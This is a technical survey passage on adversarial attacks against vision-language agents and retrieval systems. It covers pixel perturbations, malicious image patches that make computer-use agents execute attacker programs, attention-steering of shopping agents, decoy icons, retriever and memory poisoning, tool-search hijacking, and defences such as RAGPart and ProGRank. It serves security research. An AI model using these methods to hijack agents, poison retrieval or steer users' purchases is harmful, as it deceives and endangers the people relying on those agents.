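These rates depend heavily on the threshold. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) also reports that, with a required score of 0.8, its own attack succeeded on 54% of images with GPT-4o, 18% with GPT-5.4 and 25% with Claude 4.6. M-Attack, which had exceeded 90% on GPT-4o at the lenient threshold, reached 22%. Many images counted as successes at the lenient threshold therefore produce a description that is only partly like the target. A partial match might be enough to make a shopping agent skip a listing, but a seller who needs the word "brass" in the caption should expect a lower success rate.

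Attack success does not rise or fall consistently across successive models. The attack by Zhao and colleagues succeeded almost every time on GPT-4o and GPT-5 but only 60% of the time on GPT-6 Astra. On Anthropic's models, its success rate rose from 67% on Claude 3.7 to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Zhao and colleagues used a newer judge to score the newer models, which could explain part of the change. The GPT-6 figures, which come from 100 image pairs, are also noisy. For GPT-6 Astra, a repeat elsewhere in the paper gave 68%, and a test on 1,000 pairs gave 53%. Adding two surrogates that are not CLIP models raised the success rate on GPT-6 Astra from 60% to 73%.

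All the 2026 figures in the table are for a budget of 16/255. At 8/255, Nie and colleagues' success rates dropped to 52% on GPT-5.4, 40% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 53% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. At 4/255, none of the attacks that Zhao and colleagues tested succeeded more than 20% of the time on the GPT-6 models. People can sometimes see the changes made at the larger budget. When Zhao and colleagues asked participants to look for altered images, the participants picked out 42% of those made at 16/255 and 27% of those made at 8/255. They wrongly flagged only 2% of the untouched images in the 16/255 test and 7% in the 8/255 test. A shopper who isn't looking for tampering would presumably notice less.

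More reasoning does not reliably protect the target model. Nie and colleagues' attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort. Zhao and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI's o3 zoomed in on a suspicious area of the image, labeled it uncertain, and still gave an answer close to the attacker's target. The reasoning starts from the same corrupted visual features, so it may simply elaborate on them.

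The perturbations affect answers to questions as well as captions. When Nie and colleagues asked six commercial models questions about photos, altering the photos reduced average accuracy from 61% to 16%. In all these tests, however, the altered photo was the whole image. An attacker who controls only a product photo in a screenshot can alter a much smaller part of the image.

### Searching over text

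Since words can't change by tiny amounts, an attack on text has to swap whole tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a 20-token text has about 600,000 possible single-token swaps, and running the model on every one would be slow.

*HotFlip* (2017) uses the gradient to estimate the effect of all the swaps at once. It represents each position in the text as a long list with a 1 for the token that is there and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Swapping token a for token b changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss, as the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) writes it, is

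∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a.

One forward pass and one backward pass give this estimate for every position and every replacement. To change several tokens, HotFlip uses beam search, which keeps the few best partial solutions at each step and extends them. *White-to-Black* (2019) points out that this search starts from scratch for each text, and instead trains a second network on HotFlip's output to propose the changes directly.

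The estimate can be badly wrong, because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes and swapping one token for another is a much larger change. Later methods often use the gradient only to shortlist swaps, then run the model on the resulting texts to find the best one. GCG, the best-known method for computing jailbreaks, works this way. Other methods optimise the tokens' embeddings as if they were pixels, then replace each with a nearby real token.

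Gradient-free hill climbing is simpler and needs only a score. The attacker changes a random token, runs the model again, and keeps the change only if the score improves. Genetic algorithms work similarly, but with a population of texts, combining parts of the better ones. These methods usually need many more queries, but they work on models whose parameters are secret if the attacker can see some measure of progress.

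*TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) puts more than 15 such search methods into one software framework, where any method can be combined with any compatible model and goal. Ben-Tov and Sharif used a search method from jailbreak research to attack a proprietary OpenAI embedding model of the kind found in search systems. Their formulation replaces the pixel budget ε with a limit on the length of the added text or on the permitted vocabulary. The attacker can also add a penalty for unnatural wording to the score.

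### Why such inputs exist and transfer

Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial examples occupy broad, continuous regions along the gradient direction, which supports their view that networks are nearly linear. A highly irregular model would have them in isolated pockets. They also tested radial basis function networks, which respond strongly only to inputs near patterns they have learned. These networks misclassified 55% of adversarial digits, but their average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%.

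On the same account, adversarial examples transfer because networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a direction that harms one also harms others. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with images that fooled a deep network. When a simple linear classifier also got such an image wrong, it chose the same wrong digit as the deep network 85% of the time. For a radial basis function network, the figure was 54%.

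Later measurements refute a strict version of the theory, in which a network is linear between the original image and the adversarial one. A common kind of network is made up of many linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) calculated exactly where these pieces meet along a line between two images. The original and adversarial images lay on different pieces, and the line between them crossed more boundaries than lines in random directions did. Mądry and colleagues also found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the initial gradient. These results do not refute the argument that many small changes add up to a large effect, because it requires only a rough overall slope. The fast gradient sign method could hardly work as often as it does without such a slope.

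Another explanation is that models learn patterns people cannot perceive, because training rewards any pattern that predicts the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They altered training images until a network classified them as a different class, then relabelled each image with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures classified unaltered photos far better than chance. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help to identify real cats.

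On this view, attacks transfer because models trained on similar data learn the same imperceptible patterns. This is consistent with the weaker transfer from CLIP models to other encoders in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, and with the similarity that Nie and colleagues measured between the inner layers of surrogate and target models. The two accounts are compatible, since one explains how small changes add up and the other explains which changes different models respond to. Neither explains why the same attack succeeds on 97% of images with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 60% with GPT-6 Astra, so for now an attacker or tester has to try the attack on each new model.

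## What can a perturbed image make a screen-reading agent do?

Researchers with full access to an open model's parameters have built images that make an agent run a short program chosen by the attacker as soon as the images appear on its screen. Other perturbed images only bias the agent's choice, for instance toward one seller's product. Both effects weaken sharply, and sometimes disappear, when the agent runs on a model that the attacker didn't optimise against.

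### From screenshot to command

A computer-use agent repeatedly takes a screenshot, chooses an action and carries it out. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked a common design. A screen parser, itself a learned model, finds the buttons, icons and text fields, draws a numbered box around each and writes a list describing them. Ordinary code resizes the marked screenshot for the vision-language model, which receives it along with the user's request, the agent's standing instructions, a record of earlier steps and the parser's list. The vision-language model then writes out its reasoning and the next commands, such as a click on a numbered box, and another program executes the commands.

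The researchers hid their perturbations in a desktop wallpaper and in a picture posted on the social network Bluesky. They call these perturbed regions malicious image patches. Each step of the loop makes the attack harder than perturbing a photo that goes straight into a model:

- The attacker controls only his own picture, about a seventh of the screen in these tests. Everything around it can change.
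- Screenshots store whole numbers from 0 to 255, so he has to round the pixel values after every step of projected gradient descent.
- The parser provides no usable gradient. He therefore runs it first, treats its boxes as fixed and optimises the marked screenshot. This works only if no box overlaps the patch and the perturbation leaves the parser's output unchanged. The researchers checked for new boxes during optimisation and never found one.
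- The perturbation has to survive resizing, so the researchers replaced the resizing code with an approximation that gradients can pass through.
- Commands work only in an exact format. The researchers kept optimising until the model gave every token of the target program a probability above 99%.

One target program, 33 tokens long, was meant to make the computer run out of memory. The other, 52 tokens long, opened a pornographic website. Because the patch encodes the complete program, the agent doesn't have to work out how to cause the harm. Aichberger and colleagues found that less direct attacks often failed because the agent, though compromised, couldn't write the program itself.

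### How far the patches carry over

A patch optimised for one request on one screen worked every time in that setting. It often worked with other requests, but never on another screen, even when only the position of the desktop icons differed. The researchers then optimised each patch over 12 requests and 12 screens at once, which took 20,000 to 28,000 steps instead of 600 to 3,000. The table shows how often these broader patches made the agent output the exact program. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable next token, and at temperature 1 it samples from all tokens according to their probabilities.

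| What differed from the optimisation | Success at temperature 0 | Success at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 90–93% |
| Requests and screens | 100% | 75–90% |
| Requests, screens and parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |
| Screens, after the agent had browsed to the post itself | 42–67% | 38–45% |

These results all come from one model, Llama 3.2 Vision with 11 billion parameters. Another patch, optimised jointly on three Llama 3.2 models, succeeded at least 92% of the time on the two whose rates the paper reports. It failed on a fourth, the 90-billion-parameter model without instruction tuning, even though it had been optimised on the instruction-tuned version. An attacker can therefore prepare for unfamiliar requests and layouts, but has to know which model the agent runs on.

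Aichberger and colleagues reply that many agents use the same few open models, and that a picture on social media is very easy to spread. They also suggest that a patch could make an agent repost the picture, spreading the attack like a computer worm, but they leave a systematic study of this to future work. In their tests, the malicious post always came first in the feed, which favoured the attacker.

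### Redirecting attention to one product

The lamp seller wants the agent to choose his listing, which doesn't require a malicious program. A filter for harmful behaviour would let this ordinary action through. But he can't know where on the page his listing will appear, so he can't optimise the photo to produce a click at one particular spot.

Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, get round this by targeting the model's attention instead of its output. When a transformer produces a token, each of its attention heads spreads a fixed amount of weight over the earlier tokens, including those that encode pieces of the screenshot. Their attack, PRAC, increases the share of this weight that lands on the attacker's photo. It maximises the average, over output tokens t and heads h, of

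log [A_h(t, P) / A_h(t, V)].

A_h(t, P) is the weight that head h places on the photo's tokens P while the model produces token t, and A_h(t, V) is the weight it places on the whole screenshot. The objective leaves out heads that barely respond to the image and averages over every position on the page. The researchers also swapped in a new competing product every 50 steps so that the perturbation wouldn't depend on the neighbouring products.

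The test used 40 fashion items in a mock shop that displayed five products of the same kind. The perturbation budget was 8/255, and the attacker had full access to four open models with roughly 8 to 16 billion parameters. The agents chose the target product 21% of the time with the original photo and 84% of the time with the perturbed one. An attack that directly optimised the model's written answer reached 61%. Writing "Choose this product" across the photo, where any shopper would notice it, reached only 36%.

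The shop showed no prices, and all five products satisfied the request, so the agents were choosing among equally valid options. Some had little preference for the attack to overcome. When prompted for an action without reasoning, two of the models took the first product almost every time without an attack. Persuading an agent to buy a plastic lamp for someone who asked for brass could be much harder. On a mock booking site, where eight listings also differed in price and rating, PRAC raised the average selection rate from 11% to 51%, with results ranging from 26% for GLM-4.6V to 89% for Qwen3-VL.

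The averages also leave out runs that ended without a clear choice. This hardly matters for most models, but with one group of prompts, EvoCUA failed to choose in 30% of attacked runs and 38% of runs with the original photos. If all of those runs had gone against the attacker, the measured effect in that group would have nearly disappeared.

Image compression is a more practical obstacle. JPEG compression at quality 75 reduced the selection rate to roughly normal on three models and to 28% on EvoCUA. An attacker who expects compression can include it in the optimisation, which raised the average back to 41%. Many websites recompress the photos that sellers upload, so the headline 84% probably overstates what a seller who hasn't planned for compression would achieve.

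Companies often build agents by training an open model further, and Seip and Hein tested whether the attack still works on such models. On three of the four they tested, the selection rate changed by less than three percentage points. On the fourth, Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2, it fell to between 35% and 58%, still well above chance. Keeping the modified weights secret may therefore give a company little protection.

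### Steering without access to the model

In *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2025), the attacker could only edit their own listing and observe what the agent picked, without access to the model's parameters. Each page showed eight films or products. GPT-4.1 repeatedly rewrote the target's description, using the agent's choices as feedback. The attack also perturbed the thumbnail by at most 8/255, using a pool of CLIP-style models to optimise the change so that it pulled the image toward a phrase such as "Best" plus the product category and away from "Skip this".

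On the shopping pages, the combined attack made agents choose the target 71% of the time with GPT-4.1, 62% with GPT-4.1-Mini, 41% with Qwen-2.5-VL-32B and 21% with Pixtral-Large. Random choice would give 12.5%. But the rewritten text alone achieved 67%, 61%, 33% and 17% respectively. Each figure comes from 100 rounds, so a four-point gap is well within chance variation, although adding the image did not lower the rate in any of the eight comparisons across films and products.

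The rewriting was also fairly hard to detect. An older attack that inserts blunt praise into the description did about as well on GPT-4.1, at 70%. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 that one of the eight listings was manipulated and asked which, it identified the blunt version 98% of the time and the combined attack 26% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues measured the image's effect separately by perturbing thumbnails toward common shopping search terms, such as a material or a brand. The next table compares those results with PRAC's, using the prompt that PRAC was optimised for. The attacker changed only the image in every row.

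| Model | Access to parameters | Items on page | Chosen with original photo | Chosen with perturbed photo | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Full | 5 | 20% | 93% | Seip and Hein |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | Full | 5 | 22% | 83% | Seip and Hein |
| Kimi-VL | Full | 5 | 20% | 98% | Seip and Hein |
| EvoCUA-8B | Full | 5 | 22% | 75% | Seip and Hein |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | None | 5 | 21% | 25% | Seip and Hein |
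| GPT-5.4-nano | None | 5 | 21% | 18% | Seip and Hein |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | None | 8 | 7% | 25% | Jiang and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 8 | 12% | 19% | Jiang and colleagues |

Access to the parameters makes far more difference than anything else in the table. In the PRAC tests, the researchers attacked two proprietary models with a photo optimised on three open models together, and it had essentially no effect. They chose small proprietary models to match the size of the open ones, so the result is weak evidence about larger systems.

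### Attack or advertising?

Agents also respond to the kind of flattering photographs that sellers already use. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep, M R and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of images to nine models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asked them to choose a product to buy, a house, a hotel or a job candidate. An image-editing model had first changed features such as the lighting, background and framing, under instructions to keep the main subject the same.

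A single round of edits raised an image's chance of being selected by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points. Three other methods repeatedly revised the editing instructions in response to a model's feedback, and two of them often added another 10 to 30 points. The edits required no gradients, and all of them were visible. In an experiment with 154 people, participants also favoured the optimised images, choosing them in 62% to 68% of their comparisons, compared with about 30% for the originals.

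Whether an altered product photo is an attack is better judged by whether the user, looking at the same picture, could recognise what influenced the agent. A buyer can see that a lamp was photographed glowing on a tidy desk at dusk and discount the effect. A pattern that captures attention heads is an attack even if the lamp is excellent, because the buyer can't recognise its influence and so can't discount it. A perturbation budget can't make this distinction, because a new background changes pixels by far more than 8/255. Checking for a wrong output can't either, because any of the five shirts in the mock shop was a correct answer to the request.

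Visible edits can still be dishonest. Some gave houses lusher gardens or put job candidates in business clothes, which would mislead a human viewer too. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between presentation and substance can be fuzzy. The rewritten descriptions from the steering study are harder to judge. A buyer can read them, and the rules of the attack forbid false information, but their wording comes from repeated trials on the agent, much as websites tune their pages for search engines.

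The distinction between tiny perturbations and changes such as dusk lighting may matter less to the agent's builder than to the buyer, because removing the perturbations would leave the agent just as responsive to the lighting. Cherep and colleagues had an image model even out irrelevant differences between the two pictures before the models chose between them. Three passes reduced the advantage of the optimised images but did not eliminate it, and the models' answers came to depend more on which picture they received first.

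### Decoy icons

An agent that has chosen the right action can still click in the wrong place. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, caused such errors by adding ordinary icons to screenshots. A vision-language model proposed what to add and where, and software pasted in the closest match from a library of real interface icons. Rules kept the added icon from covering the correct button or looking too much like it. Each screenshot went through up to five rounds of three attempts, and each later round built on the most promising result of the one before.

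The researchers optimised decoys on two open models, then tested them on 19 models using 885 screenshots from phones, desktops and websites. An attack counted as a success if any attempt within the search budget made the model miss the correct button. By that measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only proprietary model tested, failed in 22% of cases, up from 7% after one round. With randomly chosen and placed icons, it failed in about 3%. Among the open models, UI-TARS-1.5-7B failed in 33% of cases and GUI-Owl-7B in 52%.

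Counting misses alone exaggerates the attacker's control, since random clutter made GUI-Owl-7B miss in 23% of cases. Clicks on the decoy are better evidence. Models almost never clicked a random icon, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 clicked the chosen decoys in 15% of cases, and the two open models did so in 23% to 28%. Larger models did not always do better. Within the general-purpose Qwen3-VL family, misses fell from 38% for the smallest model to 25% for the largest, but the 32-billion-parameter version of OpenCUA, a model specialised for computer use, did worse than the 7-billion-parameter version.

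These decoys transfer much better than pixel perturbations. The two sets, each optimised on a different model, gave nearly identical results on most targets. Lookalike buttons presumably exploit an ambiguity in the screen itself, whereas a perturbation exploits the details of one network. The attacker needs different access, though. He has to know the instruction and the location of the correct button, and be able to place icons almost anywhere on the screen. The website's owner can do this but a lamp seller can't, and the owner could simply move the button instead. Each test ended with a single predicted click, so the rates don't show how often an agent would notice the mistake and recover.

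### What carries over to current proprietary models

The strongest demonstrations of control all come from open-weight models, and newer attacks are still much less effective when transferred to unrelated models. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (October 2026) attacked agents browsing sites such as Amazon and Walmart. Its images made the agents select the attacker's item 94% of the time on average, and 90% when the user worded the request differently. On unrelated model families, the same images succeeded between 4.5% and 23.8% of the time.

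Proprietary models still misread some perturbed images. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described a perturbed picture of a dog as a set of tools. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 an AI-generated portrait of a woman next to a perturbed copy, and the model insisted they were different people, citing their apparent genders. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such errors occur, and the models were describing images, not operating a computer.

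Jiang and colleagues' perturbations changed what Qwen-2.5-VL reported in 70% of images, but perturbing a thumbnail made the model only 19 percentage points more likely to select it. A high rate of misdescribed images is therefore a poor guide to how often an altered photo would win the lamp seller a sale.

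## How are retrievers, memories and tool search misled?

An agent can act only on the listings, documents and tools that its search component returns. An attacker who can add text to a searchable collection can therefore manipulate the search so that it returns the attacker's entry and perhaps leaves out better ones.

A dense retriever uses a neural network, its encoder, to compute a vector for every document in advance. When a query arrives, it encodes that too and returns the k documents with the most similar vectors, usually by cosine similarity:

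cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖).

The dot product q · d multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the double bars denote a vector's length. The cosine depends only on the angle between the vectors, and a smaller angle gives a higher score. Training adjusts the encoder so that a question and a passage that answers it get similar vectors.

### One passage for many queries

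A single planted passage can rank first for several different queries, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose the vector for "brass reading lamp" points at 10° and the vector for "adjustable light for a desk" points at 50°. Each query has a genuine listing 25° away, one at −15° and the other at 75°. An attacker adds a passage whose vector points at 30°, which is 20° from both queries. Its cosine similarity to each query is 0.94, compared with 0.91 for that query's genuine listing. The planted passage therefore ranks first in both searches, even if its text doesn't describe a lamp.

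The midpoint is the best place to aim. If all vectors have length 1, the average similarity between a passage p and n queries is

(1/n) Σᵢ qᵢ · p = q̄ · p,

where q̄ is the average of the query vectors. The attacker can therefore aim at one point instead of n. This stops working when the queries are too far apart. With queries at 10° and 70°, the midpoint is 30° from each and loses to honest listings 25° away. An attacker who wants to cover many topics has to sort the queries into groups and plant one passage for each group.

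Zhong and colleagues built their attack on this idea in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023). Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues use a later version of the attack in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026). They sort training queries into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby vectors. For each cluster, they use a HotFlip search to replace tokens in a 50-token passage until the passage's vector is close to the vectors of the cluster's queries. The resulting passages are jumbles of word fragments in several languages.

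Some retrievers score documents by the dot product without dividing by the vectors' lengths, so an attacker can also raise a document's score by making its vector longer. For a query of length 1, a planted vector of length 2 that points 60° away from the query scores 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, while a legitimate document's vector of length 1 that points 25° away scores 0.91.

### Retrieval is half of the attack

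Attacks on search usually have to meet two conditions. The retriever must return the planted passage, and the passage must then change what the language model writes or does. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. A passage made of jumbled word fragments meets only the retrieval condition.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Doubt*, compared two kinds of attack on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. For each question, the attacker wanted one particular wrong answer and could add five passages to a collection of 5.2 million. Passages optimised only for the retriever produced that answer 2% to 8% of the time with three open language models. False passages in ordinary English, not tuned to the retriever, produced it 85% to 90% of the time.

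A retriever finds text on the topic of the question, so a false passage on that topic can be retrieved without any optimisation. But the attacker has to know the question in advance. The clustering attack works on queries the attacker has never seen, but the tokens that get its text retrieved don't make the language model give a false answer.

*AgentPoison* (2024) was an early attack on agents' long-term memory. According to *Query Obfuscation with Embedding-Optimized Noise (EON)* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2026), the attacker plants bad examples of how to handle a task in the agent's memory or knowledge base. The attacker also optimises a trigger, a piece of text that makes the retriever return those examples when it appears in a request. The trigger moves the query toward the planted text, the reverse of Zhong and colleagues' method. The examples can meet the second condition because the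 agent uses retrieved examples as a guide to what to do next. This attacker needs more access than the lamp seller, both to write to the memory and to get the trigger into a later request. But an agent whose memory behaves normally without the trigger would probably pass ordinary testing.

### Retrievers built on language models

Many newer retrievers use an adapted large language model as their encoder. Li and colleagues compared six of these with two retrievers that use smaller networks in the style of BERT, a 2018 text model. They planted 50 passages in each of three collections of millions of documents and gave the attacker full access to the retriever's parameters. The table shows how often at least one planted passage appeared in the top 20 results for new queries.

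| Retriever | Encoder | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | BERT-style | 95% | 89% | 99% |
| BGE-M3 | BERT-style | 21% | 6% | 55% |
| Linq | Language model | 15% | 1% | 44% |
| ReasonEmbed | Language model | 12% | 10% | 24% |
| DIVER | Language model | 21% | 8% | 14% |
| Qwen3 | Language model | 5% | 0.3% | 11% |
| ReasonIR | Language model | 4% | 0.1% | 1% |
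| GTE | Language model | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Much of the research on poisoning uses Contriever, which is by far the easiest retriever to attack. Li and colleagues attribute this largely to its use of the dot product. Results on Contriever are therefore weak evidence of how a current system would fare.

Using a language model doesn't guarantee robustness. Attacks on Linq, for example, succeeded 44% of the time on HotpotQA. Size helps somewhat. Within the Qwen3 family, attack success on HotpotQA fell from 25% for the smallest model to 11% for the largest. Li and colleagues could not explain why GTE did so well, partly because its developers have not published how they trained it. The zeros also come from a single gradient-based search method, and another method might succeed. GTE would presumably still return a false passage that is on topic, since it is designed to find on-topic passages.

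Passages optimised on one retriever rarely worked on another, with success below 1% across all pairings of the eight retrievers, even against Contriever. Image perturbations transfer far better between vision models. Li and colleagues warn that a more patient attacker could first train a copy of the target retriever and attack the copy, but they did not test this.

A retriever that resists shared passages can still give a meaningless string nearly the same vector as a real query. Gupta and colleagues started with 64 colons and replaced them with other short tokens by hill climbing, scoring each string by how close its vector was to the query's. The search tried up to 50,000 replacements per query and used no information about the tools the query would be compared with. On API-Bank, a benchmark of tool use, the finished string retrieved the same top tool as the real query in 69%, 81% and 91%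 of cases, depending on the encoder, with the highest rate on the smallest Qwen3 model. Imitating one query seems to be much easier than getting close to a whole cluster of queries.

The imitation doesn't have to be very close. For the encoder with the 81% result, the average cosine similarity between string and query was 0.77, an angle of about 40°. To see how the top tool can survive such a gap, write the string's vector as

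s = c·q + √(1 − c²)·r,

where c is the cosine similarity and r is a vector of length 1 at right angles to q. The score of a tool t is then c(q · t) + √(1 − c²)(r · t). The first term shrinks every tool's original score by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged. The top tool changes only if r favours a rival strongly enough. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, r probably has little to do with the differences between tools in most cases.

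### Chunking and reranking

The tests so far compare a query with whole passages. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* that working systems typically split documents into chunks, retrieve a shortlist of those chunks, and then reorder it with a reranker. A reranker is a second model that processes the query together with each chunk, which is slower than comparing stored vectors but more precise.

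The researchers tested three published attacks with and without these steps, on three sets of questions and six language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. They then designed a fourth attack, CRCP, for the full system. An attack succeeded if the system gave the attacker's chosen answer, and the table gives the range of success rates across all those combinations.

| Attack | Retriever only | With chunking and reranking |
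|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 84–93% | 12–17% |
| The RAG Paradox | 85–94% | 14–24% |
| Joint-GCG | 88–96% | 27–37% |
| CRCP | 90–96% | 89–96% |

The older attacks lost force because they optimised whole documents, and chunking scattered the optimised text over several pieces, none of which matched the query as well as the whole had. The researchers measured this by dividing the best chunk's similarity to the query by the whole document's. With chunks of 128 characters, or about twenty words, the median ratio for the older attacks was only 0.30 to 0.34, while a chunk needed about 0.7 to get through the reranker reliably. With chunks of 512 characters, the older attacks reached roughly 0.7, so fragmentation seems to be a serious obstacle mainly when chunks are small.

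The other reason is that rerankers favour passages that are coherent and contain an answer. Text can have a vector close to the query's without being coherent or containing an answer.

CRCP deals with both problems. A language model first drafts a natural-sounding passage that leads to the false answer. The attack then edits the passage so that each chunk makes sense alone and contains the whole message. The attack averages its objective over several chunk sizes and randomly shifted boundaries, much as attacks on images average over crops and rescaling. The objective also includes a reranker's score, which the attacker computes on an open model of the same type as the target's. With 128-character chunks, the median share of similarity that survived chunking was 0.81.

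One variation, late chunking, did weaken the new CRCP attack. It encodes the whole document before dividing it, so each chunk's vector also reflects the surrounding text. At 128 characters, CRCP's success rate was 70% to 77% with late chunking, compared with 80% to 86% with ordinary chunking.

This study is good evidence that earlier papers overstated how well their attacks would work in a complete system. But it gives little support for treating chunking and reranking as defences, because attack success rates stayed low only until somebody optimised for those steps.

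### Defences at the retriever

A defence that acts during retrieval can keep a planted passage from reaching the language model. Pathmanathan and colleagues propose two such defences. One of them, RAGPart, cuts each document into N fragments, encodes them separately and averages the vectors of every group of k fragments. It then searches once for each group and keeps the documents that come up most often.

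Five fragments can be combined into ten groups of three. If two fragments contain attack text, nine groups include at least one of them, but only three include both. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that averaging makes a single bad fragment in a group harmless, so only those three groups favour the attacker, who loses the vote. If three fragments are bad, seven groups include at least two, and the attacker wins. An attack like CRCP, which repeats its message in every chunk, would probably defeat the averaging, although neither team tested this.

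The other defence, RAGMask, relies on the fact that a planted document's rank often depends on a handful of tokens. It hides a few tokens of a retrieved document at a time and recalculates the document's similarity to the query. If the similarity drops sharply, RAGMask deletes the hidden tokens and ranks the document again.

RAGPart and RAGMask both reduced how often four retrievers returned planted documents, for all four kinds of attack tested. RAGPart stopped slightly more attacks, while RAGMask interfered less with ordinary searches but needed more computation. For one attack, the researchers trained a language model to paraphrase a document until the retriever returned it. Its output was more predictable than the genuine documents by a standard measure, so a filter for strange text would miss it.

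However, that attack targeted the retriever, not the defences. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that an attack adapted to RAGPart would need fragments with abnormally long vectors, which are hard to produce and easy to spot, but they did not try to build one. They also accept that neither method can stop a document such as "The capital of France is Berlin", because it is about the capital of France and a retriever has no information about whether it is true.

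Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, look for fragility in a different way. Their defence repeats each comparison between query and passage 20 times, randomly dropping some of the passage's tokens and some of the encoder's internal signals. Each time, it computes a gradient g, which describes how the similarity score would respond to small changes in a few of the retriever's own parameters. It then calculates

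‖average of g‖ / √(average of ‖g‖²).

The ratio is 1 if all the gradients are identical, and 0.71 if they have equal lengths but half point one way and half at right angles to that. ProGRank lowers a passage's score when the ratio is low, and adds a second penalty based on the runs that deviate most. An optimised passage tends to get a low ratio because its score depends on a few features that some of the random drops remove.

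On three sets of questions, the ProGRank defence reduced the average share of attacks that a language model judge rated as successful from between 76% and 91% to 0%. When Yin and colleagues adapted the attacks to evade ProGRank, the success rate rose only to between 2% and 3%.

These are the best results among the three retriever defences, but the test was small and favourable. Each of its 100 queries per dataset searched only 50 genuine passages, not millions. All the attacks also used optimised tokens, the weakness that ProGRank looks for, so the results don't show how well it would handle an ordinary false passage. Without an attack, the defence lowered a score for overlap with the correct answer from 0.44 to 0.30 on HotpotQA, though it slightly raised the share of exactly correct answers on Natural Questions. Each query took almost five seconds.

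Results from Chen and colleagues suggest caution about any defence tested against only a few attacks. TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG look for groups of suspiciously similar passages among the retrieved results. PoisonedRAG, which plants several passages that make the same claim in much the same way, succeeded against these defences only 2% to 3% of the time on HotpotQA. Chen and colleagues instead wrote four passages in different styles, each supporting the false answer for a different reason, and a fifth that cast doubt on the evidence for the correct answer. This raised the success rate to between 26% and 38%. Against RAGuard, which filters out strange text and passages unusually similar to the query, the success rate rose from 6% to 64% for an attacker without access to the retriever.

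The attacker got no feedback from the defences and only had to limit how much wording the passages shared. When the researchers removed this limit, the filters caught many more of the passages, and the average success rate against TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG fell from 44% to 27% in a test on one language model. They did not test ProGRank, RAGPart or RAGMask.

### Tool search

ToolHijacker, an attack on tool selection by Shi and colleagues, plants a tool that must reach the shortlist and then be chosen by the language model. The attacker can't examine or query the target's retriever, language model or tool library, so he builds a small imitation of the system, with five invented requests and some invented tools, and uses it to optimise the planted tool's description.

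The description transferred well. In a library of 9,650 genuine tools, a single planted tool reached the five-item shortlist for 95% to 97% of the requests it targeted. GPT-4o then chose it about 85% of the time overall, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 88% to 92%. By contrast, Li and colleagues measured transfer rates below 1%. Transfer was probably higher here because the part of the description aimed at the retriever starts out as a plain account of what the tool does, which any good retriever should match to the right requests. In one version of the attack, a language model writes that account from the sample requests, without using gradients.

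Handwritten prompt injections did much worse, because the retriever rarely returned them. A plain instruction to pick the attacker's tool succeeded only 4% of the time in a library of 199 tools and 27% in the large one. A filter for unnatural text, set to flag fewer than 1% of genuine tools, missed 86% of the ToolHijacker descriptions written by a language model. The target models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer ones may be harder to mislead, but they still can't choose a tool that the retriever has left off the shortlist.

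Jawad and Brunel (2026), in *ToolFlood*, exploit this by dispensing with persuasion. Their attacker publishes enough tools to fill every place on the shortlist, so the agent must either pick one of his or use none. The attack needs a list of likely requests and a publicly available encoder, but no access to the real retriever. A language model writes candidate tools, each meant to suit a random group of requests. A selection procedure then adds one tool at a time to make

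Σ min{k, N(q)}

as large as possible. The sum runs over the requests, k is the length of the shortlist, and N(q) is the number of planted tools within a chosen distance of request q. The minimum keeps the attacker from wasting tools. If the shortlist has five places and five planted tools already surround a request, a sixth adds nothing to the sum, and the procedure moves on to other requests.

On ToolBench, a large collection of tools, the attack succeeded up to 95% of the time when the attacker's tools made up about 1% of the catalogue. The planted tools in these tests did nothing, so the harm was that the agent couldn't do its job. Planted tools that worked but had a hidden purpose could also steal data. Checking the agent's choice of tool would come too late, because the genuine tools are no longer among its options.

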